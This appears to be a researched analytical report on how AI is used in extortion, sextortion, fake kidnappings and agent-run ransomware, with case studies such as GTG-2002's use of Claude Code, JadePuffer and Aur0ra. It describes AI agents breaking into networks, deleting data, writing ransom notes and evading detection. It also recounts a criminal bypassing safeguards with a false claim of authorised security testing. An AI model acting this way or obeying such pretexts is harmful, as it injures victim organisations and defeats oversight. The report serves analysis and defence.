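The strongest support comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), which reports two randomised trials with 492 German university students. The students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. The researchers preregistered the prediction that human partners would create more closeness, but on emotional topics the AI created more, as long as participants thought it was a person. This seems to be because the AI revealed more about "itself", which encouraged participants to feel close to it. The researchers generated its answers in February 2024, using a Google model with very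 little prompting. But both the AI's answers and the human ones were written beforehand, so neither partner had to react to anything, and nobody asked the participants for a favour.

Telling participants that they were talking to an AI reduced the closeness they felt. But when 307 people rated answers from a supposed dating match in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (Dubé, 2026), it made no significant difference whether they thought a person or an AI had written them. An AI had written all the answers, so the study can't compare AI-written answers with human ones.

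AI has done worse in longer studies where participants knew when they were talking to a chatbot. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Those who texted a fellow student every day became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did not, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy. The students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep texting afterwards. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for four weeks. They enjoyed the conversations but reported more loneliness at the end than the control group. Neither trial involved deception, so they don't contradict Gressel and colleagues, but they suggest that a week of pleasant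 chat is a poor guide to how strong a bond will be after several months.

The best evidence that AI can keep up a deception for longer comes from using it against scammers. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that posed as a promising victim on social media and waited for scammers to write. Over seven weeks in mid-2025, it talked to 568 scammer accounts. Excluding the shortest exchanges, the conversations lasted 7.8 days on average and 46 days at most. Most scammers asked at some point whether they were talking to a real person, and a fifth of the conversations included a request for a selfie.

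The scammers were suspicious and experienced, yet the AI kept many of them talking. A person supervised it, approving the first ten exchanges with each account and checking in at regular intervals after that, so the system was not autonomous. The scammers also had a financial reason to keep talking. Some may have used chatbots for part of their writing, since one sent the "victim" a request to improve a sentence that was evidently meant for a chatbot.

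Current models do seem to comply when asked to play a scammer. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, a study from the security company F-Secure, Squire (2026) asked ten off-the-shelf models to play a seller who offers a free item and collects a delivery fee in advance. Eight did so in almost every conversation. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations, at a cost of about 2.5 cents per payment. But the same model played both seller and buyer each time, so the 61% success rate is very weak evidence of how people would respond. Unlike the seven-day experiment, the study included a target who pushed back. Of the four simulated buyers, only a guarded one who wanted to know who the seller was resisted much. The most compliant sellers got around this resistance by inventing names and phone numbers.

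### What the experiment implies for coercion

Extortion requires some of the abilities the agent showed in those seven days. Negotiations can last for days, and the negotiator has to remember what the victim has said, stick to one story, explain away mistakes and time demands well. An early-2025 model with some extra software could do these things well enough to satisfy volunteers in a friendly chat.

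However, nobody in the experiment had a reason to resist. Participants could refuse the app without penalty and leave the study whenever they liked. The agent's main advantage over the human partners was warmth, which would help little once it had made a threat. The ten installations therefore can't show whether an agent would be better or worse than a person at making threats.

They are more informative about how an extorter gets leverage. A person who will install an unfamiliar app for a friend they met seven days ago might also send that friend a photograph or install a harmful app. In schemes that start with affection and turn to threats, an agent could slowly build the friendship and leave the demand to a person, or the demand could be sent in a short message that needs no charm.

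## Sexual extortion and fabricated evidence

Sexual extortion for money, which agencies often call financial sextortion, also starts with affection and turns to threats, but the friendship is much shorter. With fabricated images, extorters could skip the friendship, because someone who can make a convincing intimate image doesn't have to persuade anyone to send one.

### How the scheme works

eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion*, a notice from Australia's online safety regulator, describes the usual course. An offender with an invented identity contacts someone on a dating app or social network and quickly moves the conversation to a private messaging service. The offender sends intimate images, pretending to be the person in them, and asks for some in return. Meanwhile, the offender searches the target's social media accounts for friends and relatives. Once the target has sent something,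 the offender threatens to show it to those people unless the target pays, often with a countdown to create panic.

Paying rarely ends the threats. The offender still has the images and now knows that the victim will pay. eSafety advises victims to stop all contact, report and block the account, and find support. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, urges children to get help before they decide whether to pay (NCMEC, 2026).

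According to Axios' *AI's darkest turn* (2025), NCMEC noticed in late 2023 that offenders were blackmailing children much more quickly than before, when an interaction could last days or even years. A short exchange should be easier to automate than romance-baiting, because an agent wouldn't have to remember a week of conversation. Offenders also repeat themselves. eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3* describes "highly recognisable patterns" of common phrases and scripts in extortion for money. But if a scheme takes little of a person's time per victim, an agent can save less labour.

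### Who commits it and who reports it

Many offenders are overseas, according to eSafety. MinneapoliMedia's *As sextortion surges nationwide, Blaine police urge families to act fast* mentions organised networks in West Africa. If IJM is right, some offenders work in the scam compounds of Southeast Asia. Others want more images, or control over a current or former partner, rather than money.

eSafety and the Australian Institute of Criminology surveyed 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18. In the institute's *New research highlights nature of sexual extortion experiences among Australian adolescents*, its director said sexual extortion was about equally common among all genders. Male victims more often faced demands for money and dealt with a stranger, while female victims more often faced demands for intimate material. Figures dominated by men and boys therefore mostly describe extortion for money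 by strangers, which is also the kind an organiser would want to automate.

eSafety received more than 3,300 reports of sexual extortion in 2025. Males made 86% of them, and men aged 18 to 24 alone made 42%. In Britain, children can report sexual imagery of themselves to Report Remove, a helpline that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the counselling service Childline. According to the IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026), its analysts confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 reports in 2025. Of those, 394 involved sexual extortion, and boys made 98% of the extortion reports.

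The largest numbers come from the United States. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counted more than 75,000 submissions about sexual extortion. About 64,000 of these included the person's age. The last column of the table shows each group's average loss per submission, including submissions from people who paid nothing.

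| Age | Submissions | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People in their twenties file the most complaints, but people aged 60 and over lose about twenty times as much per complaint as those under 20. An organiser who cared only about money would target older people, especially when paying for each hour of chat. Cheap automated conversation would weaken that incentive by making it worthwhile to pursue a victim who can pay only $100.

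Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm, especially to young people. In its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC says it knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who took their own lives after offenders extorted them in this way.

NCMEC received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024. In Britain, Report Remove had received more reports of sexual extortion by the middle of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Some of this growth reflects better reporting. A 2024 American law, the REPORT Act, requires online services to report the enticement of children, the category that includes financial sextortion. Childline's director also thinks that more children know about Report Remove and are willing to use it. Better reporting probably doesn't explain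 the whole increase, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it comes from offenders doing more, let alone from offenders using AI.

### What fabrication changes

In the usual scheme, the offender has nothing to threaten a target with unless the target sends an image. An offender who can fabricate an image needs only ordinary photographs, which many people have already put online. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) cites a July 2026 warning from the charity and Britain's National Crime Agency that criminals could turn everyday photos into lifelike abuse imagery "with very little difficulty".

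Because offenders can fabricate intimate images from ordinary photographs, almost anyone with a public photograph is now a possible victim, not just people who respond to a stranger. Never sharing intimate images used to remove most of the risk, but now removes less of it. Offenders can also prepare fabricated images of many people at once before making contact, then begin with the demand. This lets them skip the flirtation, which takes patience and some skill.

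Offenders who use fabricated images also lose an advantage. Someone who has sent a real image often feels partly responsible and has a secret to keep, which helps the offender isolate them. A person whose image is fabricated has done nothing they need to hide, and can truthfully tell a parent so. This may make it easier to ask for help, but it doesn't remove the fear. Classmates may still believe the image is real, and Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC says that children who contact Childline about fake images of themselves can often be "frightened, ashamed, and unsure where to turn".

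### How many cases involve fakes

None of the four agencies' 2025 figures shows how many people offenders extorted with AI-made images. The IWF's figures come closest. Since 2025, children using Report Remove have been able to say they believe an image is fake, whether made with AI or other editing tools. They did so in 397 reports in 2025, about a fifth of the total, and in 420 in the first half of 2026. The IWF publishes the number of reports involving suspected fakes and the number involving extortion, but not the number involving both.

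The overlap between AI-generated abuse images and sexual extortion may be small. Girls appear most often in the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF found in the first half of 2026, whereas boys make nearly all the reports of sexual extortion. NCMEC is also tracking cases in which classmates make and spread fake images of each other. These cases cause serious harm but usually don't involve an organised demand for money. A rise in fake images therefore isn't evidence of an equal rise in extortion.

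NCMEC's own figures on AI are even less useful for measuring extortion. *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) shows that reports linked to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The total for 2025 reached 1.5 million. Amazon submitted more than 1.1 million of those after finding suspected abuse material in data for training AI models, and its reports contained no usable information about offenders or victims. About 182,000 others involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC doesn't say how many involved someone using such material to demand money.

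The FBI tags a complaint as related to AI when the complaint mentions AI. In 2025, 1,764 of its 89,129 extortion complaints had the tag, or 2%. The bureau gives no separate figure for sexual extortion. The tag is a crude measure because it depends on what victims notice and mention. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise how much AI was involved. But people usually know whether they posed for an intimate picture, so they should be better at spotting a fabricated image than a chatbot. If fakes had become the main form of leverage by 2025, the share would probably have been well above 2%. Most extorters in these complaints seem to have relied on real images, other threats or bluff.

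### Fake kidnappings

Fabricated photographs can support threats of violence too. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (December 2025) warns about "virtual kidnappings", in which nobody has been kidnapped. A criminal texts someone, claims to be holding a relative, and demands a ransom, often threatening extreme violence if it isn't paid at once. The criminal then sends a realistic photo or video of the relative, made by altering pictures from social media. Close inspection may reveal mistakes, such as a missing scar or tattoo, so some criminals send the image in a message that disappears before the family can study it.

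A fake kidnapping works only while the family believes it, but a fake intimate image can threaten a victim who knows it is fake. If the family reaches the relative by phone, the threat is over. Public knowledge of fabrication should therefore weaken fake kidnappings much more. The FBI's advice, which depends on that knowledge, is to try to contact the relative before paying and to agree in advance on a code word that only the family knows.

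The warning gives no number of cases. The FBI's annual figures include a related crime, the "distress" scam, in which criminals imitate a relative's voice and invent an emergency. Complainants reported losing more than $5 million to such scams in 2025, compared with $632 million to investment scams with a link to AI. Criminals seem to earn far more from these investment scams than from using AI to frighten people, although families who paid a false ransom may be too embarrassed to report it.

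An organiser could easily automate the first message and the photograph. The conversation that follows is harder to automate, because a terrified parent will ask to speak to the child. Many criminals presumably fail at that point unless they can invent a reason to refuse or produce a convincing voice.

### Bluff emails before AI

Criminals automated coercion years before language models could hold a conversation. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019), in *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, examined 4,340,736 emails that a security company's spam filter had caught, most of them between October 2018 and February 2019. The senders typically claimed to have hacked the recipient's computer and recorded compromising videos, which they threatened to send to the recipient's contacts. The videos did not exist. The emails came from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals can rent.

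To find out what the spammers earned, the researchers collected the 12,533 Bitcoin addresses where the emails told people to send money. Only 245 had ever received any. Anyone who spends from two addresses in one transaction normally controls both, so the researchers could identify more addresses that probably belonged to the same owners. They then excluded payments that didn't match the amounts demanded and transfers between the spammers' own addresses. This left 2,252 to 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million in total and averaging about $577. One entity probably controlled the finances of most of the campaigns.

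The spammers earned far less per email than the 30 cents or so that comes from dividing their income by the number of emails in the sample. The filter stopped every email in the sample, so the people who paid must have received others, and nobody knows how many the spammers sent in total. The researchers' estimate of costs allows a rough guess. They assumed that the spammers rented a botnet for $10,000 a month, which would pay for 100 million emails. If the spammers sent that many every month, they earned about 0.12 cents per email, and one email in roughly 480,000 led to a payment. Each email would have cost 0.01 cents to send, and one payment per 5.8 million emails would have covered the rent.

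These campaigns needed very little labour because the spammers left out most of the work of extortion. They emailed whole lists of addresses instead of choosing targets, and lied about having leverage instead of obtaining it. They set a fixed price and never negotiated, and recipients who doubted the story or couldn't afford the price didn't pay. An AI agent could cheaply look up each recipient, adjust the demand and answer replies, which would extend the methods of human extorters to the millions of people whom spammers could only bluff.

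### Would better threats make more people pay?

About half of the emails quoted a password supposedly belonging to the recipient, evidently to make the bluff more convincing. The researchers checked a sample of the passwords and found 51% of them in public collections of leaked data. The spammers didn't ask for more money when they had a password, although they did adjust their prices by language, from an average of $249 in Spanish to $745 in English. They also reused the same Bitcoin addresses across different versions of the threat, so neither they nor anyone else could tell which version worked best. With separate addresses, the campaigns could have been close to a natural experiment on whether personal details increase payment.

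The necessary improvement is not large. Suppose that a model could research and write a personal email for a tenth of a cent, an invented but not absurd price. The total cost per email would rise from 0.01 to 0.11 cents. On the rough figures above, nearly twice as many recipients would have to pay for the spammer to make the same profit per email, one in 260,000 instead of one in 480,000. That seems achievable for an email that names the recipient's employer and sister. A fabricated image would cost more to make but should also frighten people more.

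The FBI's data weakly suggest the same. The average reported loss was about $1,670 in extortion complaints that mentioned AI and about $1,370 in the rest. A few large payments could explain the difference, and people who lose more may write longer complaints that are more likely to mention AI.

Familiarity with fakes, however, should weaken these threats. If everyone knows that anybody's face can appear in a false image, a victim's friends are more likely to dismiss one, and the victim has less reason to pay. Real images may also lose some of their power because victims can claim they are fake, which would make extortion less profitable even for offenders who never use AI.

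Reports kept rising through 2025 and into 2026, even though fakes were in the news throughout. Familiarity with fakes has therefore not yet stopped offenders from trying, but the reports don't show whether a smaller share of targets now pay. Familiarity also protects people unevenly. An adult may be able to laugh off a fake in front of colleagues who have read about them, but a 14-year-old has to worry about a whole school, where some people will share the image whether they believe it or not.

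Fabrication will probably do more to increase the number of people threatened than the share who pay. Total harm could grow even if that share fell. The bluff emails made money although almost everybody ignored them, so extortion can stay profitable despite a good deal of public scepticism, as long as each attempt costs very little.

### Who writes the messages

eSafety mentions two uses of generative AI by sexual extorters. It helps them create attractive and relatable characters, and it helps them polish their scripts, in which spelling and grammar mistakes used to give them away. Both are assisted uses, with a person still choosing what to send. The FBI describes something closer to automation in investment scams, where criminals use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to its target.

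An agent could probably handle the first half of a sexual extortion scheme by itself. The AI personas in the dating-app network that Anthropic described already chatted without human help, and flirting with someone until they send a photograph is not obviously harder. Judging by the examples that eSafety has published from victims' screenshots, the threats that follow are short, repetitive and crude, and don't need to be well written.

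Complaint figures would be slow to show such a change, since victims can rarely tell whether a person is typing. NCMEC also says that offenders are moving more quickly to encrypted apps, some of which report little or nothing to it. Phones and accounts seized from offenders would be a better source, because they could show whether a person or an agent wrote the messages.

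## The 2025 extortion campaign run with Claude Code

An AI company's own records can also show who wrote an extorter's threats. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the fullest account based on such records, describes how a criminal the company tracks as GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

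The criminal used Claude Code, which can read files, write programs and run commands on a computer, against other people's networks. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data, whereas a ransomware gang would have locked it. An organisation with good backups can recover locked files without paying, but backups can't stop stolen data from being published.

The criminal also wrote a file of instructions for Claude Code to use in every session. It listed preferred methods and which targets to prioritize, and falsely claimed that the user was testing companies' security under official support contracts. Professional testers break into networks with the owner's permission, so this claim gave the model an innocent explanation for much of the work. The claim doesn't explain the ransom notes, and Anthropic doesn't say how the criminal got Claude to write them.

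### Who did what

| Step | What Claude Code did | What the person did | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems and sorted the weak ones by country and technology | Set the priorities | Supervised |
| Obtaining leverage | Helped break into networks, then copied and organised the data | Gave instructions during the break-ins | Supervised |
| Making the threat | Chose the sums and wrote the notes | Decided to extort | Supervised |
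| Negotiating | Suggested points to press | Unknown | Assisted at most |
| Collecting payment | Wrote demands for Bitcoin | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laundering | Nothing reported | Unknown | Unknown |

The first three steps were close to autonomous. According to Anthropic, the standing instructions were only a guide, and Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. When security software detected the criminal's tools, Claude Code came up with new ways to disguise them. But Anthropic is inconsistent about Claude's role, calling it an "active operator" in one place and describing its part in the break-ins as "providing guidance" in another. The company also doesn't say how long the agent worked between instructions or how often the criminal overruled it, so "supervised" is the safest label.

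### Prices and threats

Choosing how much to demand takes skill, because someone has to read the victim's accounts and judge what it could afford. Claude did this using the stolen financial data. It then wrote notes that included the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, and threatened consequences under its industry's regulations. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that increased over time, and appeared on the victims' machines when they started up.

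Claude also wrote "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each theft. The criminal could blackmail the organisation, sell the data to other criminals, or extort people whose details were in it. Extorting individuals usually takes too much labour to be worthwhile. An agent could change that by doing the labour, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the criminal tried to extort individuals.

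Nobody can know whether the ransom amounts were "optimal", as Anthropic describes them, without knowing what the victims would have paid. One sample plan has a space for the probability that the extortion will succeed. Claude had no obvious source for that number, and a criminal who trusted a bad guess could easily ask for too much and get nothing.

The sample texts that Anthropic published from this case are simulations. Anthropic's staff created the sample ransom note after analysing files from the real operation, according to the company's summary of the report, although one caption could suggest that Claude wrote it. The samples probably show what sort of things the real notes contained, but their wording and spelling mistakes aren't evidence of how well Claude writes threats.

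### Did anyone negotiate or pay?

Anthropic doesn't describe Claude exchanging messages with a victim, and doesn't report that anyone paid. Gizmodo also said it was unclear how many organisations had paid or how much the hacker had made. Each note gave the victim a separate email address for replies, so Anthropic would not have seen any negotiation unless the criminal copied the messages into Claude.

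The closest thing to negotiation is a list of recommended points in one of the simulated samples, where the victim is a government financial institution. The points include the number of customers exposed, the risk of regulatory penalties and the political consequences. A person could use such a list to prepare for a negotiation, but there is no evidence that Claude negotiated with a victim, for example by responding to a claim that insurance would cover only a third of the demand.

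Three payments of $500,000 would have exceeded what the senders of bluff emails collected in 11 months, but the campaign may have earned nothing. The case is therefore very weak evidence that an agent's demands succeed, though it is good evidence that an agent can do most of the work leading up to them.

### What others added to the story

Some descriptions of the case go further than the report. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Klein co-wrote the report and has seen the evidence, but the report describes nothing after the ransom notes, so his phrase fits the theft better than the extortion.

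The campaign group Public Citizen made larger claims than Anthropic in *AI-Powered Cybercrime Spree Shows Why Regulation Cannot Wait*. It wrote that the hack "extorted at least 17 companies" and exposed classified defence information. Anthropic counted organisations potentially affected, some of which were not companies, and doesn't say how many received a demand. It describes the defence documents as export-controlled, a much broader category than classified.

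Reports also differ on how long the campaign lasted. The Hacker News (2025) dates it to July 2025, while Gizmodo says it lasted more than three months. Both could be right, because Anthropic counted the 17 organisations "in just the last month" and the criminal may have started earlier. The duration affects how much labour the agent seems to have saved. Klein said the campaign appeared to be the work of one person outside the United States. Seventeen organisations in a month would be about one every two days, which is very fast for one person, compared with about one every five days over three months.

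### Anthropic's response and its critics

Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier (a program that sorts messages or conversations into categories) for this type of activity, and introduced another new detection method. It also shared technical indicators, traces that help defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere, with "key partners" according to the full report, or "relevant authorities" according to the summary.

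Anthropic apparently found the campaign through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", in which investigators look for misuse instead of waiting for an automatic alarm. By then the criminal had reached many of the victims, which may be why the company wanted its standard enforcement system to catch similar behaviour in future.

Outsiders can verify very little of this account because Anthropic didn't name the victims, publish indicators from the case or reproduce the real ransom notes. Critics raised the same problem a few months later with Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had also used Claude. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators and that the attackers' techniques were all "off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop. A consultant quoted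 by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

Klein replied that Anthropic shares indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it. This helps those organisations defend themselves, but the public still can't check the company's account of what happened. Anthropic has mixed incentives, since a crime committed with its product is embarrassing but also advertises how capable the product is. Beaumont's point about familiar techniques matters less for extortion, because an agent that carries out ordinary attacks saves its user as much labour as one that invents new ones.

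Anthropic's September 2026 report did include indicators. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), security experts largely applauded the report, although it gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

### Smaller cases from August 2025

Two of the fraud cases in the August report involve work that an extorter would also need. In one, a user of a Russian-language hacking forum demonstrated a system that used Claude to analyse stealer logs, which are data that malware copies from infected computers. The system sorted the websites each person visited into categories, ranked their interests by how often they visited, and built a profile of their behaviour. This could help an extorter find people with money and something to hide. Anthropic presents it as a way to choose targets for later attacks and doesn't mention any threats.

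The other case was a Telegram bot marketed to romance scammers. It offered several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. A scammer could ask it for a compliment to send to a target, or for help with profile pictures. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them paid for it or ran scams. AI assisted these scammers much as it did the compound workers who pasted victims' messages into ChatGPT.

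In a third case, a seller based in Britain offered ransomware packages for $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently couldn't have built them without Claude, but buyers would still have had to find victims, break in and negotiate. North Korean operatives also used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs that they seemed unable to do by themselves. That scheme was employment fraud, and Anthropic describes no threats in it.

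### Later cases

The GTG-2002 criminal used AI in a way that was still uncommon months later. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack tools, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network after breaking in. The share of accounts the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail.

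In the September 2026 report, the suspected affiliates of the data-extortion group ShinyHunters worked on a larger scale than GTG-2002. After one break-in at a software provider, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. When such groups steal from a provider, they often threaten to leak the customers' data as well as the provider's. One theft can give them leverage over many organisations while they need to negotiate with only one.

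The Russian-speaking actor who had sought up to $2.5 million for one victim's data also moved faster than GTG-2002. In a later campaign, this actor attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one successful method with small changes. The goal was access to AI models, including an unreleased one, not extortion.

Anthropic says little about what any of these criminals earned. One attacker linked to the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted, but these payments were bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws), not ransoms. Anthropic says people in the operations it studied were still heavily involved in choosing targets, deciding how to make money and reviewing results. It doesn't describe an agent negotiating with a victim in either of the extortion cases.

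The same report describes a French-speaking activist who broke into at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics. The activist used Claude to build a search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. Anthropic mentions no demand, so this was exposure rather than extortion. But it shows that one person with an agent can organise stolen records about a very large number of individuals, as an extorter would need to do for the third option in GTG-2002's profit plans.

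OpenAI's published cases are further from AI-run extortion. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, aimed at young men in Indonesia, that used both an automated chatbot and people who prompted ChatGPT by hand. The scam network in Poipet came closer to extortion when its members posed as police and demanded fines. Conversations in its accounts mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify those losses.

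According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), Google reported that an attacker, probably seeking money, built a team of agents that compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator. Credential theft can be an early step in extortion, since stolen logins can give access to private data, but a thief can also sell the logins without contacting a victim.

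## Ransomware attacks using AI agents in 2026

Unlike GTG-2002, who only stole data, ransomware gangs usually also encrypt it and offer to sell the victim a key. Encryption gives an AI agent more to get wrong, because a mistake can destroy the data the victim would pay to recover.

Security companies described three cases in 2026 in which AI agents seem to have done much of the work. People were involved in all three, but their roles differed.

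| Case | What people did | What AI did | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| JadePuffer, June | Chose the victim, set up the servers and supplied a stolen password | Explored the network, locked and deleted data, left the ransom note | Autonomous |
| Aur0ra, from April | Broke in, set objectives, deployed the ransomware and negotiated | Explored networks, searched for passwords and gained wider access | Supervised |
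| 3AM, September | Probably chose each task | Probably wrote commands and corrected errors | Assisted or supervised |

### JadePuffer

The security company Sysdig gave the name JadePuffer to the unknown person or group behind an attack in late June 2026, although many writers use it for the AI agent. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) described the attack as having "no human at the keyboard".

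*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) is Sysdig's own account of the attack. The agent entered a server that ran software for building AI applications and searched it for passwords. It then attacked its real target, a separate database server, from there. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note in the database. It also deleted entire databases. In all, it ran more than 600 separate pieces of code.

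The first server was probably a decoy, because Clark mentions text planted there for an intruder to read. That would explain how Sysdig captured so much of the agent's code. But Sysdig never saw the instructions the operator gave the agent, so it had to infer from the code who or what was in charge.

The code was full of comments that explained each action and noted, for example, which databases were worth the most. These comments suggest that a language model wrote the code, since models annotate code by default and people rarely annotate code they will use only once. They don't show that an AI agent ran the attack, because a person could have asked a chatbot for the same scripts and run them by hand.

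The speed of the agent's corrections is better evidence. At one point the agent created an administrator account for itself and couldn't log in. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent a 15-line correction that dealt with the cause, and it logged in 11 seconds later. An ordinary program can retry just as fast, but it can't work out why something failed unless its author foresaw the problem. A person could work it out, but would need more than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. Clark found similar corrections throughout the attack.

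The agent also acted on the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the words, and it did so in sessions weeks apart.

This evidence makes it very likely that a model was reading results and choosing the next action, but it doesn't show that the model chose to commit the crime. Clark told CyberScoop (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*) that a person had set up the operation, built the servers behind it and picked the victim. The agent also logged in to the target's database using a password with high-level access that it hadn't found during the attack. Clark wrote in his report only that the password's origin is unknown, but CyberScoop takes its use as a sign that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in.

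In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, objects that the phrase "end to end" leaves out the beginning of the attack. He thinks second-hand reports overlooked the operator, who can be held responsible, and made it sound as if agents were picking targets on their own.

Walton is right about responsibility, but the omission matters less than it might seem to how much human labour an attack requires. An operator can build the servers once and use them against many victims, and choosing a victim may take minutes. The stolen password is a more serious limit because the operator needs a new way into each target.

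### Why JadePuffer largely failed as extortion

Ransomware gangs sell victims the key to decrypt their data. JadePuffer's agent generated a random key and displayed it once, but according to Clark it never saved the key or sent it anywhere. The operator might have been able to find it in the agent's log, if there was one, but nothing suggests that anyone had planned for that.

Even with the key, the victim could have recovered only the configuration records, not the deleted databases. According to a comment in the agent's code, the data had already been backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that any of it was copied there. The operator therefore probably had no data to return or publish.

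A victim that believed the note could still have paid, and learned only afterwards that the operator could not unlock the files. But a careful victim asks for proof first, usually by sending a locked file for the operator to unlock, and this operator could not have done so.

It is also doubtful that the money would have reached the operator. Programming documentation uses the ransom note's Bitcoin address as an example, so the address appears many times in language models' training data. The address also works, and had received about 46 bitcoins in 737 transactions. Somebody had moved every deposit on immediately.

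Clark offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, in which case the wallet belongs to a stranger, or the operator may control the wallet. The first seems much more likely, because the second requires the operator to own, by coincidence, the same address that is printed in the manuals. If the first is right, the 46 bitcoins aren't evidence of the operator's income, and a victim who followed the instructions would have paid the stranger instead of the operator.

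The email address in the note was probably genuine, since it reappeared in the operator's next attack. A victim who emailed it before paying could have received a correct payment address, but Clark reports no such exchange.

The security company ZeroFox concluded from the case that autonomous agents were unreliable and likely to produce "operationally broken extortion demands". That was a fair description in June, but by July the operator had fixed the worst problems. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes a return to the same server with a purpose-built ransomware program. The program locked files so that they could be unlocked with a private key that never has to be on the victim's machine. According to the ransom note, the victim would receive payment instructions and a key within 48 hours of sending an email, but the key would be deleted if they didn't write within seven days.

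The new program looked for about 180 file types, including trained AI models and the data used to train them. Sysdig estimates that replacing one such model costs between $75,000 and $500,000. The program could not send data out, and Sysdig saw no sign of theft by other means, so the operator was relying entirely on victims not having good backups.

Sysdig had published the contact address before the second attack, so anyone could have copied it. But a copycat would gain nothing by directing victims to a mailbox that somebody else reads. The second attack also came from the same IP address as the first.

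The agent still improvised when it failed to download the ransomware to the right place, writing and revising scripts until it got round the problem in under six minutes. But it no longer had to invent a way to handle keys, because ordinary software handled them the same way every time. An operator can use an agent for the unpredictable parts of an attack and a fixed program for the parts that mustn't go wrong, so the lost key is weak evidence that agents can't run a ransomware attack. Clark doesn't report a payment from the second attack either, so there is no evidence yet that it can make money.

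### Aur0ra and the affiliate's files

The JadePuffer investigators saw only the agent's actions, but researchers studying the ransomware group Aur0ra (also spelled Aurora) could also read the orders an agent was given. Aur0ra has been active since April 2026 and works with affiliates, criminals who break into networks and share the ransom with the group. One Russian-speaking affiliate left a whole working directory open on the internet, and the security company CloudSEK (2026) examined it. The directory held stolen data, the affiliate's command history, and conversations with Cursor, an AI coding assistant that can also run commands.

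Sophos, another security company, recovered Cursor records from the group in late August. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) summarises the records. People broke into the networks and deployed the ransomware. Between those two steps, they gave agents stolen logins, a target and an objective. The agents then mapped the network, looked for passwords in documents and backups, and moved from one machine to another with little further input.

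The operators sometimes stepped in. One told the agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try something less likely to be detected. Another asked it to find the victim's backup servers.

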